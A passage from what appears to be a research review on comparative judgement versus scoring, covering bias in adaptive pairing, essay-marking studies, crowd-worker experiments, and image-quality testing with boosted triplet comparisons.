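Random pairing produces many comparisons with predictable results. If A is almost certain to beat B, we learn little about either from seeing it win. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is A's chance of winning. It is greatest when p is 50%. Pollitt calculates that a comparison carries 96% of the maximum when p is 60%, 64% when it is 80% and 36% when it is 90%.

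Judges need more comparisons to reach the same precision when the pieces differ in quality. Sixteen comparisons between equally good pieces give the same precision as 25 if the better piece wins 80% of the time, or 44 if it wins 90%.

Adaptive comparison is meant to save this effort by choosing close pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how it worked in a Goldsmiths, University of London project on school design portfolios. The software paired the portfolios at random in the first round. For the next three rounds, it matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. It then estimated every portfolio's score and paired those about 0.67 logits apart, so that the better one should win two times in three. It updated the estimates after each round.

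The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the reported SSR of the scores was high, at 0.95. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported an even higher SSR of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive exercises and found that choosing pairs adaptively can greatly inflate SSR. Even random data, with no real order to find, could produce values above 0.8.

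For example, suppose 100 essays are equally good and the judges choose between them by tossing a coin. After four Swiss rounds, about six essays will have won every time. If later pairings were random, these lucky essays would meet opponents from the whole set and win about half the time, so their scores would drift back towards the middle. Under adaptive pairing, they mostly meet each other and other lucky essays. They still win about half the time, but the model predicts this for top-scoring essays facing their equals, so their scores stay high. Few later comparisons pair top-scoring essays with bottom-scoring ones, so there is little chance to expose the mistake.

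SSR compares the spread of the fitted scores with their standard errors. The lucky and unlucky streaks widen the spread, while the apparently close pairs keep the standard errors small. If the fitted scores had a spread of 1.2 and standard errors of 0.5, SSR would be 0.83, even though the true reliability was zero.

The 150 English essays show that the problem also occurs with real judges. The reported SSR was 0.97 for adaptive comparison and 0.72 for random comparison. If both figures were right and both exercises measured the same quality, adaptive comparison should have correlated about 16% more strongly with the other English results than random comparison did, at about 0.66 and 0.71. The actual correlations were 0.512 and 0.578, slightly below those for random comparison. The researchers who ran the two exercises also had judges compare a subset of the essays in every possible pairing.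 Using these results to correct for the stretched scale lowered the adaptive SSR from 0.97 to 0.84.

Adaptive pairing is one cause of this bias. According to Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, SSR may also be too high when judges have different ideas of quality or when the true differences between the pieces are small. A high SSR for a set of nearly equal answers therefore needs checking even if the pairs were random.

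### Repairing adaptive comparison

The developers of the Goldsmiths software also found the problem in their own data. Kimbell reports that two teams of judges used it to rank the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The reported SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If the scores had been that reliable and both teams had valued the same things, the correlation should have been about 0.95. Two earlier studies in mathematics had much better correlations, 0.86 and 0.87, with SSR of around 0.9.

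The developers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, then simulated exercises with 100 pieces and different pairing rules, and found that the inflation was worst in the early rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits between paired pieces. They also recommended at least 15 rounds of judging for the smaller gap, or 12 for the larger one, before anyone relies on SSR. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds seemed sensible. RM Education, which now owns the software, has adopted the changes, and RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes Bramley's criticism as vital to improving the product.

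Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble when random pairing gives a trustworthy result with a few more rounds. Kimbell answered that organisers can turn adaptivity up or down rather than abandon it. The formula for information suggests that the work adaptive pairing saves depends heavily on how varied the pieces are. A comparison across a gap of 1.5 logits carries about 60% of the maximum information, and one across 2.5 logits carries only 28%. If the true scores have a spread of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, random pairs carry about 50% on average. Pairing pieces 1.5 logits apart is then only a little more efficient than random pairing, and pairing them 2.5 logits apart is less efficient. Rangel-Smith and Lynch also considered a spread of 6.6, which they associated with expert judges. Random pairs would then average only about 17%, so avoiding lopsided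 comparisons would save a lot of work.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, prefer to keep the close pairs and change how the software calculates the scores. Most programs pull extreme scores towards the middle, partly to stop a piece that wins every comparison from getting an infinite score. The usual method bases the strength of this pull on the share of comparisons a piece wins. Under adaptive pairing, even the best pieces win only about half of their comparisons, so the pull nearly disappears just when the scores are too spread out.

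The pull can instead be based on a piece's expected win rate against the whole set, including pieces it was never compared with. Hamilton and Tawn simulated exercises with 100 pieces and 20 comparisons per piece. All four methods they tried worked reasonably well with random pairs, but only this one effectively reduced the bias under Swiss pairing. A further correction based on resampling could remove much of the bias. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, had by then stopped investigating its own adaptive system because of concerns about reliability. Hamilton and Tawn think this reluctance keeps comparative judgement less efficient than it could be.

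## Essay methods compared for the same marking time

Benton and Gallacher's examiners were no more accurate when they compared essays than when they marked them. But making one comparison takes less time than marking one essay, so an exam board could collect more comparisons for the same money. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) timed examiners using three methods to find which gave the best results per hour.

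They took 450 essays from a 2019 GCSE English Language paper and split them into three sets of 150 with the same distribution of marks. Fifteen examiners from the pool that normally marks the paper then worked through the sets, using one method for each:

- In pairwise comparison, each essay met 20 randomly chosen opponents.
- In ranking, examiners sorted packs of ten essays from best to worst, and each essay appeared in eight packs.
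- In levels-only scoring, ten of the examiners scored 75 essays each with a short rubric, so every essay got five scores.

One examiner's choices fitted the statistical model badly. Leaving these out reduced the averages to 18.67 comparisons and 7.5 packs per essay.

Levels-only scoring is a simplified version of ordinary marking. The usual mark scheme has six levels for content and organisation and four for vocabulary, sentences, spelling and punctuation. Each level covers a range of marks, so an examiner who puts an essay in the top level for language still has to choose between 13, 14, 15 and 16. Examiners find this second choice slow and difficult, and earlier research at Cambridge suggested that it adds little information. In levels-only scoring, they skip it and add the levels for the two parts to get a score out of ten.

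The table shows some results for each method. "Predictive value" is the correlation with the students' marks for a similar essay in another paper of the same GCSE. For ranking, each pack counts as one judgement.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.61–0.73 (from another study) | 0.60–0.64 |
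| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

On average, a levels-only score took 3.1 minutes and an ordinary mark took 8.9 minutes. A comparison took 3.7 minutes, or about 1.8 minutes for each of the two essays. In the time it takes to give each essay one ordinary mark, an exam board could therefore get about three levels-only scores or five comparisons per essay.

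A single levels-only score predicted the other essay about as well as an ordinary mark did (a correlation of 0.62 against 0.63 for the same students), in roughly a third of the time. Three scores raised the correlation to 0.71, a statistically significant improvement on ordinary marking. Five comparisons took about as long as three scores but brought no such gain. The correlation was 0.61 with four comparisons and 0.66 with six, against 0.64 for one ordinary mark on the same essays. Comparisons reached 0.71 only with ten per essay, which took about twice as long as three levels-only scores.

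### Why the quick scores did better

If k examiners score an essay independently and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of their average follows from the reliability of one score, ρ:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the general form of the correction for split-half reliability. With ρ = 0.63, it predicts 0.84 for three scores and 0.89 for five, almost exactly what Walland and Benton found.

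The same approach gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons equal one score. The ratio ρ / (1 − ρ) measures real variation per unit of error, and it grows in proportion to the number of judgements. It is 1.7 for one levels-only score and 6.7 for 18.67 comparisons, or about 0.36 per comparison. One levels-only score is therefore worth nearly five comparisons. It takes only 1.7 times as long as one essay's share of a comparison, so scoring was almost three times as productive per minute of examiners' time.

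A levels-only score gives more information than a win or a loss because it places the essay at one of 11 points, using written descriptions that all the examiners share. These presumably helped keep differences in severity between examiners small. Any remaining differences count as error in the reliability of 0.63, so adjusting for severity might have raised it a little.

The table probably makes small numbers of comparisons look worse than they are. If reliability had really fallen from 0.87 to 0.38 when the researchers cut the comparisons to four per essay, the predictive value should have dropped from 0.74 to about 0.49. It dropped only to 0.61, which suggests a reliability of about 0.6. SSR can be too low when there are few comparisons, because the model tends to overestimate the standard errors. Even with a correction for this, reliability would be much lower for five comparisons than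 for three levels-only scores, at roughly 0.64 against 0.84.

Ranking each essay in three packs gave a reliability of 0.80 but a predictive value of only 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 that an ordinary mark achieved for the same essays. An examiner who misreads one essay and puts it first in a pack of ten gives it nine undeserved wins at once. A model that treats these wins as separate pieces of evidence will be too confident in the result. Ranking also saved no time per essay, because sorting a pack took half an hour.

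### How firm the result is

Walland and Benton used different essays for each method because examiners would have worked faster on essays they had already read. This made the times more realistic but weakened the comparison between methods. With two separate sets of 150 essays and correlations near 0.7, the difference between the correlations has a standard error of about 0.06. The correlations for three levels-only scores and five comparisons differed by about 0.07, and none of the differences in predictive value between the three new methods was statistically significant. Comparisons within each set give better evidence. There, three levels-only scores outperformed the ordinary mark, and five comparisons did not.

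The reliabilities are also hard to compare. The figure for levels-only scoring comes from splitting the variation in scores into the part due to essays and the part due to examiners, while the figure for comparisons comes from the fitted model. The two sets of scores are also on different scales. Nobody measured the reliability of ordinary marking in this study, and the range of 0.61 to 0.73 comes from research on the writing of 11-year-olds.

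The time for ordinary marking came from the live exam, where examiners had real deadlines and responsibility for students' grades. Some of the saving from levels-only scoring may therefore come from the relaxed setting of an experiment. This doesn't affect how levels-only scoring compares with pairs, since the same pool of examiners did both in the same conditions. But their speeds varied widely. One examiner typically took 38 seconds over a pair, and another took six and a half minutes. The study also didn't count the time spent writing mark schemes and training and monitoring examiners, which might be lower for comparisons.

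As in Benton and Gallacher's study, the result to be predicted was an ordinary mark, but Walland and Benton also report a follow-up in which examiners judged the second essay by comparison instead. Comparisons of the first essay predicted that result no better than they had predicted the mark.

Levels-only scoring also worked on longer essays, though it saved less time. Ireland and de Groot (2023), in *Multiple marking using the Levels-only method for A level English Literature*, had ten examiners score 150 complete A-level scripts, with four examiners scoring each script. Reliability was 0.68 for one score, 0.81 for two and 0.86 for three. A levels-only score took 10.8 minutes and an ordinary mark 22.9, so only two scores fit in the time of one ordinary mark. Two scores predicted students' marks on another paper slightly better than one ordinary mark did (0.71 against 0.68). The examiners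 liked the speed, but their most common complaint was feeling unsure of their decisions.

### History answers marked, ranked and compared

Holmes, Black and Morin of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, got a more favourable result for comparisons. Their *Marking reliability studies 2017* used 60 answers to each of three history questions from AS papers, which students usually take at 17. The questions asked students to analyse historical sources, and examiners agreed less about these answers than about most others on the same papers.

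Six to eight examiners marked the answers to each question in the usual way. A partly overlapping group of 12 to 15 ranked all 60 answers and also compared them in pairs. This group used a diagram of the qualities of a good historical answer instead of the mark scheme. For the ranking, the principal examiner chose six or seven answers, ranging from weak to strong, as anchors. The other examiners decided which two anchors an answer fell between, then compared it with its neighbours to settle its exact place.

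Ranking and marking did equally well. On average, an examiner's order correlated with the principal examiner's at 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the people who ranked the answers had never marked the paper before, which should have put ranking at a disadvantage, but they had a day of training on how to apply the diagram and the anchors.

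The pairwise comparisons produced only one pooled order per question, so no individual examiner's order could be compared with the principal's. Holmes and colleagues instead tested how well each method predicted the students' marks on another history paper. With all the data, the three methods predicted about equally well, with average correlations between 0.56 and 0.58. The researchers then discarded comparisons at random to see how few were needed. On one question, 4.2 comparisons per answer predicted as well as one marker, and 5.0 predicted as well as two. At five minutes per pair, shared between the two answers, that meant 10.5 and 12.5 minutes per answer. The researchers estimated that marking took up to 15 minutes per answer for one marker and 30 for two, so comparisons appeared to take much less time than double marking.

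The advantage over double marking is doubtful. Nobody timed the markers, so the 15 minutes comes from examiners' recollections of how long the ranking took. Those ranged from 4 to 40 hours for the whole task. The model was also close to failing with only four or five comparisons per answer. Holmes and colleagues point out that an organiser could not know the minimum number of comparisons in advance and would have to pay for extra ones as a safety margin.

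The finding that comparisons match a single marker is more credible, because Walland and Benton found the same. In both Ofqual's study and their GCSE study, four or five comparisons per piece predicted about as well as one ordinary mark and took about as long. In the GCSE study, only a much faster way of scoring did better than comparisons, and Ofqual did not try it.

### Scoring against benchmark essays

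Judges can also score each text by comparing it with a few fixed examples, called benchmarks. This gives the judge a second text to look at, as a pairwise comparison does, while still producing a score that shows roughly how much better or worse the new text is. Because the benchmarks stay the same, the scores keep their meaning from one batch to the next.

Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, tried this on 183 texts in which Belgian primary pupils explained to an alien what a school is. The scale had five benchmark texts, scored at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 points, with notes on the strengths and weaknesses of each. Judges could give any score between or beyond these, so a text slightly better than the middle benchmark might get 104.

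The judges were university students with no experience of marking. Two of them scored every text against the benchmarks. Two separate groups of six, one trained and one untrained, made pairwise comparisons, about 15 per text. Each judge worked for about four hours.

| Method | Judges | Total hours | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks | 2 | 8 | 0.91 |
| Pairs, trained judges | 6 | 24 | 0.82 |
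| Pairs, untrained judges | 6 | 24 | 0.79 |

One person scoring against benchmarks was thus about as reliable as six people comparing pairs. The two methods also seem to have measured the same thing. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the trained comparison judges' scores, about as high as the reliability of the two sets of scores allows.

But two judges are a very small sample, and this pair may have agreed unusually well. Bouwer and colleagues cite earlier studies of benchmark scoring with reliabilities from 0.72 to 0.90. The table's figures also exclude the work of building the scale, which requires finding texts that clearly represent each level. This scale suits only descriptive texts about schools. One solution is to use both methods in turn. Judges first compare a batch of texts in pairs, the organisers pick benchmarks from the resulting ranking, and individual judges then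 score all later texts against them.

The benchmark scores also bunched in the middle. About 76% of the texts scored between the second-lowest and second-highest benchmark texts, compared with 43% when judges compared pairs. Bouwer and colleagues suspect that the benchmark judges avoided the ends of the scale. Bunching leaves less room to separate texts of similar quality, although the high reliability suggests that the judges still put most texts in a consistent order.

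### How many comparisons to collect

Advice about the number of comparisons is easy to misread because researchers count in two ways. If judges make 1,000 comparisons of 100 essays, there are ten comparisons for every essay, but each essay appears in 20 because a comparison involves two essays. The table uses the same count for all three recommendations. It includes a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues of 49 comparison exercises in education. Kinnear and colleagues set out to check that meta-analysis with their larger collection.

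| Source | Appearances per piece | Comparisons for 100 pieces | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues (2019) | 10–14 | 500–700 | SSR of 0.70 |
| Verhavert and colleagues (2019) | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 | SSR of 0.90 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | SSR of at least 0.80 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | 41 | 2,050 | An SSR that is close to the true reliability |

The first two sources drew their conclusions from real exercises. Kinnear and colleagues analysed the 64 exercises in their collection that had definitely not used adaptive pairing. They found that the number of times each piece appeared in a comparison explained only 28% of the variation in scale separation reliability (SSR). Even among exercises with an SSR above 0.8, 9% had a split-half reliability below 0.7. For unfamiliar kinds of material, they advise doubling the number of comparisons so that each half of the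 judges can produce a usable ranking.

Crompvoets and colleagues simulated exercises with a known true reliability to find how many comparisons it took before SSR was a safe guide to it. Once each piece had appeared in 41 comparisons, SSR was reliably no more than 0.10 below the true value, even in the hardest case they used for their advice, with 20 pieces of similar quality. A margin of 0.05 took 72 comparisons per piece, and 0.03 took 112. Fewer comparisons may still produce a good ranking, but the organiser can't rely on SSR to confirm it.

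At the speed of the GCSE examiners, 1,000 comparisons of 100 essays would take about 61 hours and give a reliability of about 0.87. Four levels-only scores per essay would give the same reliability in about 21 hours.

All of this advice depends on how much the pieces vary. If s is the spread of the true scores, R is the reliability wanted and I is the average of p(1 − p) over all the pairs, each piece has to appear in

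n = R / ((1 − R) × s² × I)

comparisons. For a reliability of 0.8 with random pairs, n is about 12 if the spread is 1.5 logits, 22 if it is 1 and 70 if it is 0.5. Someone who follows a rule based on ordinary school essays will therefore collect far too few comparisons for a set of nearly equal answers. Disagreement about what is good has a similar effect, because it pulls the average scores together. In three of the exercises that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas. SSR stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons.

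Levels-only scoring might lose some of its time advantage over comparison if the essays were more alike. Walland and Benton's results for pairs imply a spread in essay quality of about 1.6 logits. Suppose the essays had varied only a third as much, while the examiners made errors of the same size. Levels-only scoring would then need nine times as many scores to reach the same reliability, while comparison would need only about six times as many judgements, because fewer pairs would contain one clearly better essay. The time advantage of levels-only scoring would shrink from roughly threefold to twofold. It could shrink further if examiners often saw that one essay was slightly better than another but had to put both in the same level.

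## Crowd workers scoring and comparing the same items

The essay studies used trained examiners and could check their judgements only against other marks. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, usually have no training, but many of their tasks have a known right answer. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) used such tasks to find out which format gives less noisy answers. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) revised some of the results and extended the theory.

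### Why scores seem certain to win

It seems provable that scoring can never do worse than comparing. If a worker guesses that the person in one photograph is 34 and the person in another is 41, we can work out which one the worker thinks is older, but we couldn't recover the two ages from the comparison alone. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, processing data never adds information about the truth. The best estimate from comparisons should therefore never beat the best estimate from scores.

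The theorem is correct, but it covers only comparisons calculated from the scores. A worker who looks at two photographs and picks the older person may never think of a number. Shah and colleagues explain that the argument assumes a direct choice contains the same kind of random error as the difference between two scores. If direct choices contain less error, they can hold information that the scores lack.

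Benton and Gallacher's pseudo-comparison tested the same assumption with examiners and found little difference. The crowd experiments tested it with untrained people.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

For each of seven tasks, Shah and colleagues recruited 100 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, paid them 20 cents each, and randomly assigned them to score or to compare. In the age task, workers either typed an age for each of ten photographs or picked the older person in each pair. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. The table gives the results from the final version of the work, published in 2016. The times are medians for the whole task.

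| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of misspelt words | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
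| Relevance of an image to a search | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them in all five tasks that had a right answer. The tagline and search-result tasks had no right answer, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing did slightly worse than scoring on taglines, where workers agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

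The advantage varied a great deal. It was largest for circles, probably because people can easily see which of two circles is bigger but find it awkward to estimate the percentage of a box that a circle fills. It was small for spelling, the task most like a search for subtle flaws, with mistakes such as "reneual", "pasing" and "intiation". Workers identified the paragraph with more mistakes 60% of the time when comparing and 58% when counting. Seeing a second paragraph does little to help a worker notice a misspelt word in the first, and the worker still has to read both closely.

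### Do people really answer differently?

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested whether direct choices and converted scores follow the same pattern. They counted how often each item beat each other item in the two sets of data, then shuffled the labels "compared" and "scored" many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the real one. For six of the tasks combined, excluding circles, it would do so 0.3% of the time (p = 0.003).

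Most of this evidence comes from the photographs, the only task with a significant result (p = 0.001). Combining the p-values from the other five tasks by Fisher's method gives about 0.35, which is no evidence of a difference. But the test behind each p-value checks for any change in any pair, so it can easily miss a modest gain in accuracy spread over many pairs. For piano notes, it gave a p-value of 0.51, although the error rates of 20% and 29% are about 2.4 standard errors apart. For photographs, the choices clearly differed, but the error rates were little more than one standard error apart. The data therefore show that people can answer differently when they compare, but are good evidence of greater accuracy only for some tasks.

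The numbers of responses that Rastogi and colleagues report imply that each worker who compared photographs judged five pairs, while each worker who scored them gave ten ages. Comparing was quicker for the same number of photographs mainly because it required half as many answers. Each comparison took about 6 seconds, against 7 for a score. In the other five tasks, a comparison took about 1 to 1.5 times as long as a score.

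### How much less noise a comparison needs

Shah and colleagues model a score as the item's true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. They model direct comparisons with the simplest case of Thurstone's law, where the error in the difference between two items has standard deviation σ. Subtracting one score from another gives an error with standard deviation √2σ_c, so direct comparisons are more accurate than comparisons derived from scores when σ is less than √2σ_c. The 2015 version stated that σ was less than σ_c, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The final version corrected this.

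Comparisons can be more accurate than scores and still give a worse estimate, because each comparison discards the size of the difference. If workers give n scores spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is σ_c²d/n, where σ_c is the noise level of the scores. For n comparisons with noise level σ, it is a constant times σ²d/n. Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows, so which format is better depends only on the two noise levels and the range of true values, not on the number of answers collected.

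Shah and colleagues could not calculate the constant exactly. Their upper and lower bounds in the 2014 version differ by a factor of at least 400,000, a gap too wide to guide a choice. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, have since improved the lower bounds.

For many items of nearly equal quality, however, the constant is about π/4. Comparing then gives the better estimate from the same number of answers only if

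σ < 1.13 σ_c

To break even, direct choices therefore need about 20% less noise than converted scores, equivalent to the 36% cut in variance needed for exam scripts. As a rough check, if all the pairs in a task are equally far apart, the error rates imply that comparing cut the noise by 39% for circles, 34% for piano notes, 20% for spelling, 15% for ages and 12% for distances. On this estimate, comparing was worthwhile for circles and piano notes and broke even for spelling. Comparing would look better if workers also differed in severity.

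Shah and colleagues tested the combined answers of five randomly chosen workers in three of the tasks, repeating the draw 100 times. Comparing items gave a lower squared error than scoring them for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and nearly the same error for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). The combined comparisons also put more pairs in the right order than the combined scores did, both for piano notes (76% against 65%) and for spelling (64% against 56%).

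For distances, the combined scores apparently ordered only 54% of pairs correctly, against 77% for comparisons. The 54% is hard to believe, since individual workers' scores had an error rate of only 20%. The 2014 version gave that error rate as 46%, which would fit the combined result. Shah and colleagues later changed the error rate to 20% but left the combined result as it was, so the 54% probably reflects the old data.

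The 2014 paper advises organisers to try both formats on a few items with known answers, measure the noise in each, and then use the theoretical limits to choose between them. Those limits are so far apart that organisers can use them to choose only when one format is much noisier than the other.

### What the second piece adds

Comparing items can also look better than scoring them simply because the judge reads more. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out faint signals from noise, lets us calculate the size of this advantage.

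Suppose a judge's suspicion of a piece varies randomly from one reading to the next, with a standard deviation of one unit. A flaw raises the average suspicion by d′ ("d-prime") units, so d′ measures how visible the flaw is. A judge who reads one piece calls it flawed if their suspicion exceeds a threshold. If half of all pieces are flawed, the best threshold is halfway between the average suspicion for flawed and unflawed pieces, and the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

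A judge who reads a flawed piece and a sound one can reject whichever seems more suspicious. The difference in suspicion averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so an unbiased choice is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). The table also shows how many independent judges are needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time, calculated with the same formula as for exam scripts.

| Visibility d′ | Verdict on one piece | Choice between two | Verdicts needed | Choices needed |
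|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 67 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% | 420 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 53% | 1,700 | 850 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Comparing needs half as many judgements, but each takes two readings, so the total amount of reading is the same. A second reading of the same piece can be just as useful as reading another piece to compare it with. If two judges each give the piece a fine-grained suspicion score, averaging their scores reduces the random error by a factor of √2, and a verdict based on the average is also right with probability Φ(d′/√2).

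The data processing argument also holds in this model, because the judge forms the same impressions in both formats. A judge who gave each of the two pieces a precise score would order them correctly exactly as often as one who compared them. The advantage crowd workers had when comparing circles and piano notes must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of turning an impression into a number.

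### When judges have different thresholds

These figures assume that every judge uses the best threshold. For a flaw with d′ = 1, that threshold is 0.5. A lenient judge who objects only when suspicion passes 1.5 rejects 31% of flawed pieces and 7% of sound ones, and so is right 62% of the time. The same judge would choose correctly between a flawed piece and a sound one 76% of the time, because the choice requires no threshold.

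If thresholds vary from judge to judge around the best value with a standard deviation of τ, the average verdict is right with probability

Φ(d′ / (2√(1 + τ²)))

With τ = 1, the accuracy of verdicts falls from 69% to 64% for a flaw with d′ = 1, and from 54% to 53% for one with d′ = 0.2. For faint flaws, reaching the same certainty then takes four times as many verdicts as choices, but only twice as much reading, because each choice involves reading two pieces. Statistical methods can correct for differences in judges' severity when each judge scores many pieces, but a crowd worker may score only a few.

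If nobody notices a flaw in a single piece, comparing helps only if the second piece raises d′ itself.

### What scores still offer

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that keeping only the order of each judge's scores throws away information, even when judges' scales differ in unknown ways. Many researchers have concluded that only the order is worth keeping in that case. But always trusting the higher score can be no better than guessing. Suppose two reviewers each read one of two papers, assigned at random. A lenient reviewer would give the better paper 9 and the weaker one 8, while a strict reviewer would give them 4 and 2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 9 and the weaker one scores 2. If the strict reviewer gets it, it scores only 4 and the weaker one scores 8.

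The gap between the scores is smaller, however, in the assignment where the higher score is wrong. Wang and Shah show that this holds whenever the higher score is right in only one of the two assignments. Their rule picks the paper with the higher score more often than not, and does so more often as the gap grows. One version would be right 52% of the time in this example, and the rule beats guessing however distorted the reviewers' scales are. The gain can be tiny, and the proof assumes that a reviewer's scores always agree with that reviewer's own ranking. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd tasks because of this assumption.

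*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) suggests collecting both ratings and comparisons. Its model treats a rating as a comparison with a hidden threshold, much like the verdicts above, but gives all raters the same threshold. In the paper's simulations, ratings first identify the items that seem best, and most of the comparisons then go to those items. With 100 items and a comparison costing as much as eight like-or-dislike ratings, combining the two raised accuracy, measured with more weight on the top items, from about 0.6 to over 0.9.

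That result came from the largest budget Fageot and colleagues tried, equivalent to 1,000 ratings per item. The simulation also assumed that the best items differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to compare. Ratings, comparisons and the mixture all performed about equally well with less extreme differences, equal costs and random pairs.

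## Images with barely visible damage

Comparing two pieces helps people notice a flaw they would otherwise miss only if the second piece makes the flaw easier to see. Researchers who test image compression have built a comparison method that does make flaws easier to see. Compression programs, or codecs, make image files smaller by discarding detail, which can blur textures, shift colours or leave blocky patches. Good codecs now do so little damage that viewers often can't tell a compressed photograph from the original, but engineers still need to know which codec does the least.

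### Why ratings stop separating good images

In the traditional test, absolute category rating, viewers see one image at a time and rate it bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. Researchers score these ratings from 1 to 5 and average them. A more sensitive version also shows the original and asks how annoying the damage is.

*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes several weaknesses of these scales. Viewers understand the categories differently, and the step from "good" to "excellent" may not be the same size as the step from "fair" to "good". Someone who has already called one image excellent also has no higher grade for a better one, so the scores of good images bunch together, an effect called saturation. *AIC-3 Contribution from Cloudinary* (Sneyers, Ben Baruch and Vaxman) reports that the confidence intervals of compressed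 images start to overlap with those of the original while the compression is still fairly heavy.

Viewers can also report damage that isn't there. Men and colleagues collected 50 ratings for each of several hundred images, on a scale from 0 for imperceptible damage to 4 for very annoying damage. Exact copies of the originals scored above 1, the rating for "perceptible but not annoying", on average. The researchers suspect that viewers had come to expect damage because nearly all the other images had some.

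*Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997) compared the two formats directly. Viewers who had to pick the better of two images chose the uncompressed one 66.8% of the time. They were significantly worse at detecting such small differences when they used a rating scale.

### The just noticeable difference

Comparisons have no top grade, and they let researchers measure damage in a unit called the just noticeable difference (JND). Two images are one JND apart if half of viewers notice which is better. The other half guess, and half of the guesses are right, so 75% of viewers choose correctly. Under the simplest version of Thurstone's law, the share of correct choices for any gap is

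P = Φ(0.674 × gap in JND)

Choices are correct 57% of the time at a gap of 0.25 JND, 91% at 2 JND and 98% at 3 JND. One JND is thus about 1.1 logits on the Bradley–Terry scale. Despite the name, a difference smaller than one JND may still be visible, but it affects choices less.

### Making the damage easier to see

Men and colleagues wanted to enlarge the gap instead of collecting ever more judgements. In their method, boosted triplet comparison, viewers see two damaged versions of a photograph together with the original and pick the version that looks closer to it. The researchers make the damage more visible in three ways, which they can combine:

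- Amplification doubles the difference between each pixel and the same pixel in the original. If compression has changed a value from 100 to 104, the viewer sees 108.
- Zooming crops the images to half their width and height, then enlarges what is left to full size.
- Flicker alternates each damaged version with the original, switching eight times a second. Viewers then pick the side that flickers more strongly, which should be the more damaged one.

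Flicker helps because any change happens in the same place on the screen, so viewers don't have to remember a detail while they look across to the other image.

The main experiment used ten photographs and seven kinds of damage, including blur, noise and compression. Each kind had 12 levels, spaced about 0.25 just noticeable differences (JND) apart. The researchers added the damage themselves, so they knew the right order. Across all their experiments, they collected over 1.7 million responses from crowd workers, and about 1.3 million passed the checks for careless work. The table shows the average results, counting "not sure" as half right.

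| Presentation | Correct | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.0% | 2.3 s |
| Amplification | 80.0% | 2.2 s |
| Zooming | 80.0% | 2.2 s |
| Flicker | 84.7% | 2.2 s |
| Zooming and flicker | 88.0% | 2.0 s |
| All three | 86.3% | 2.0 s |

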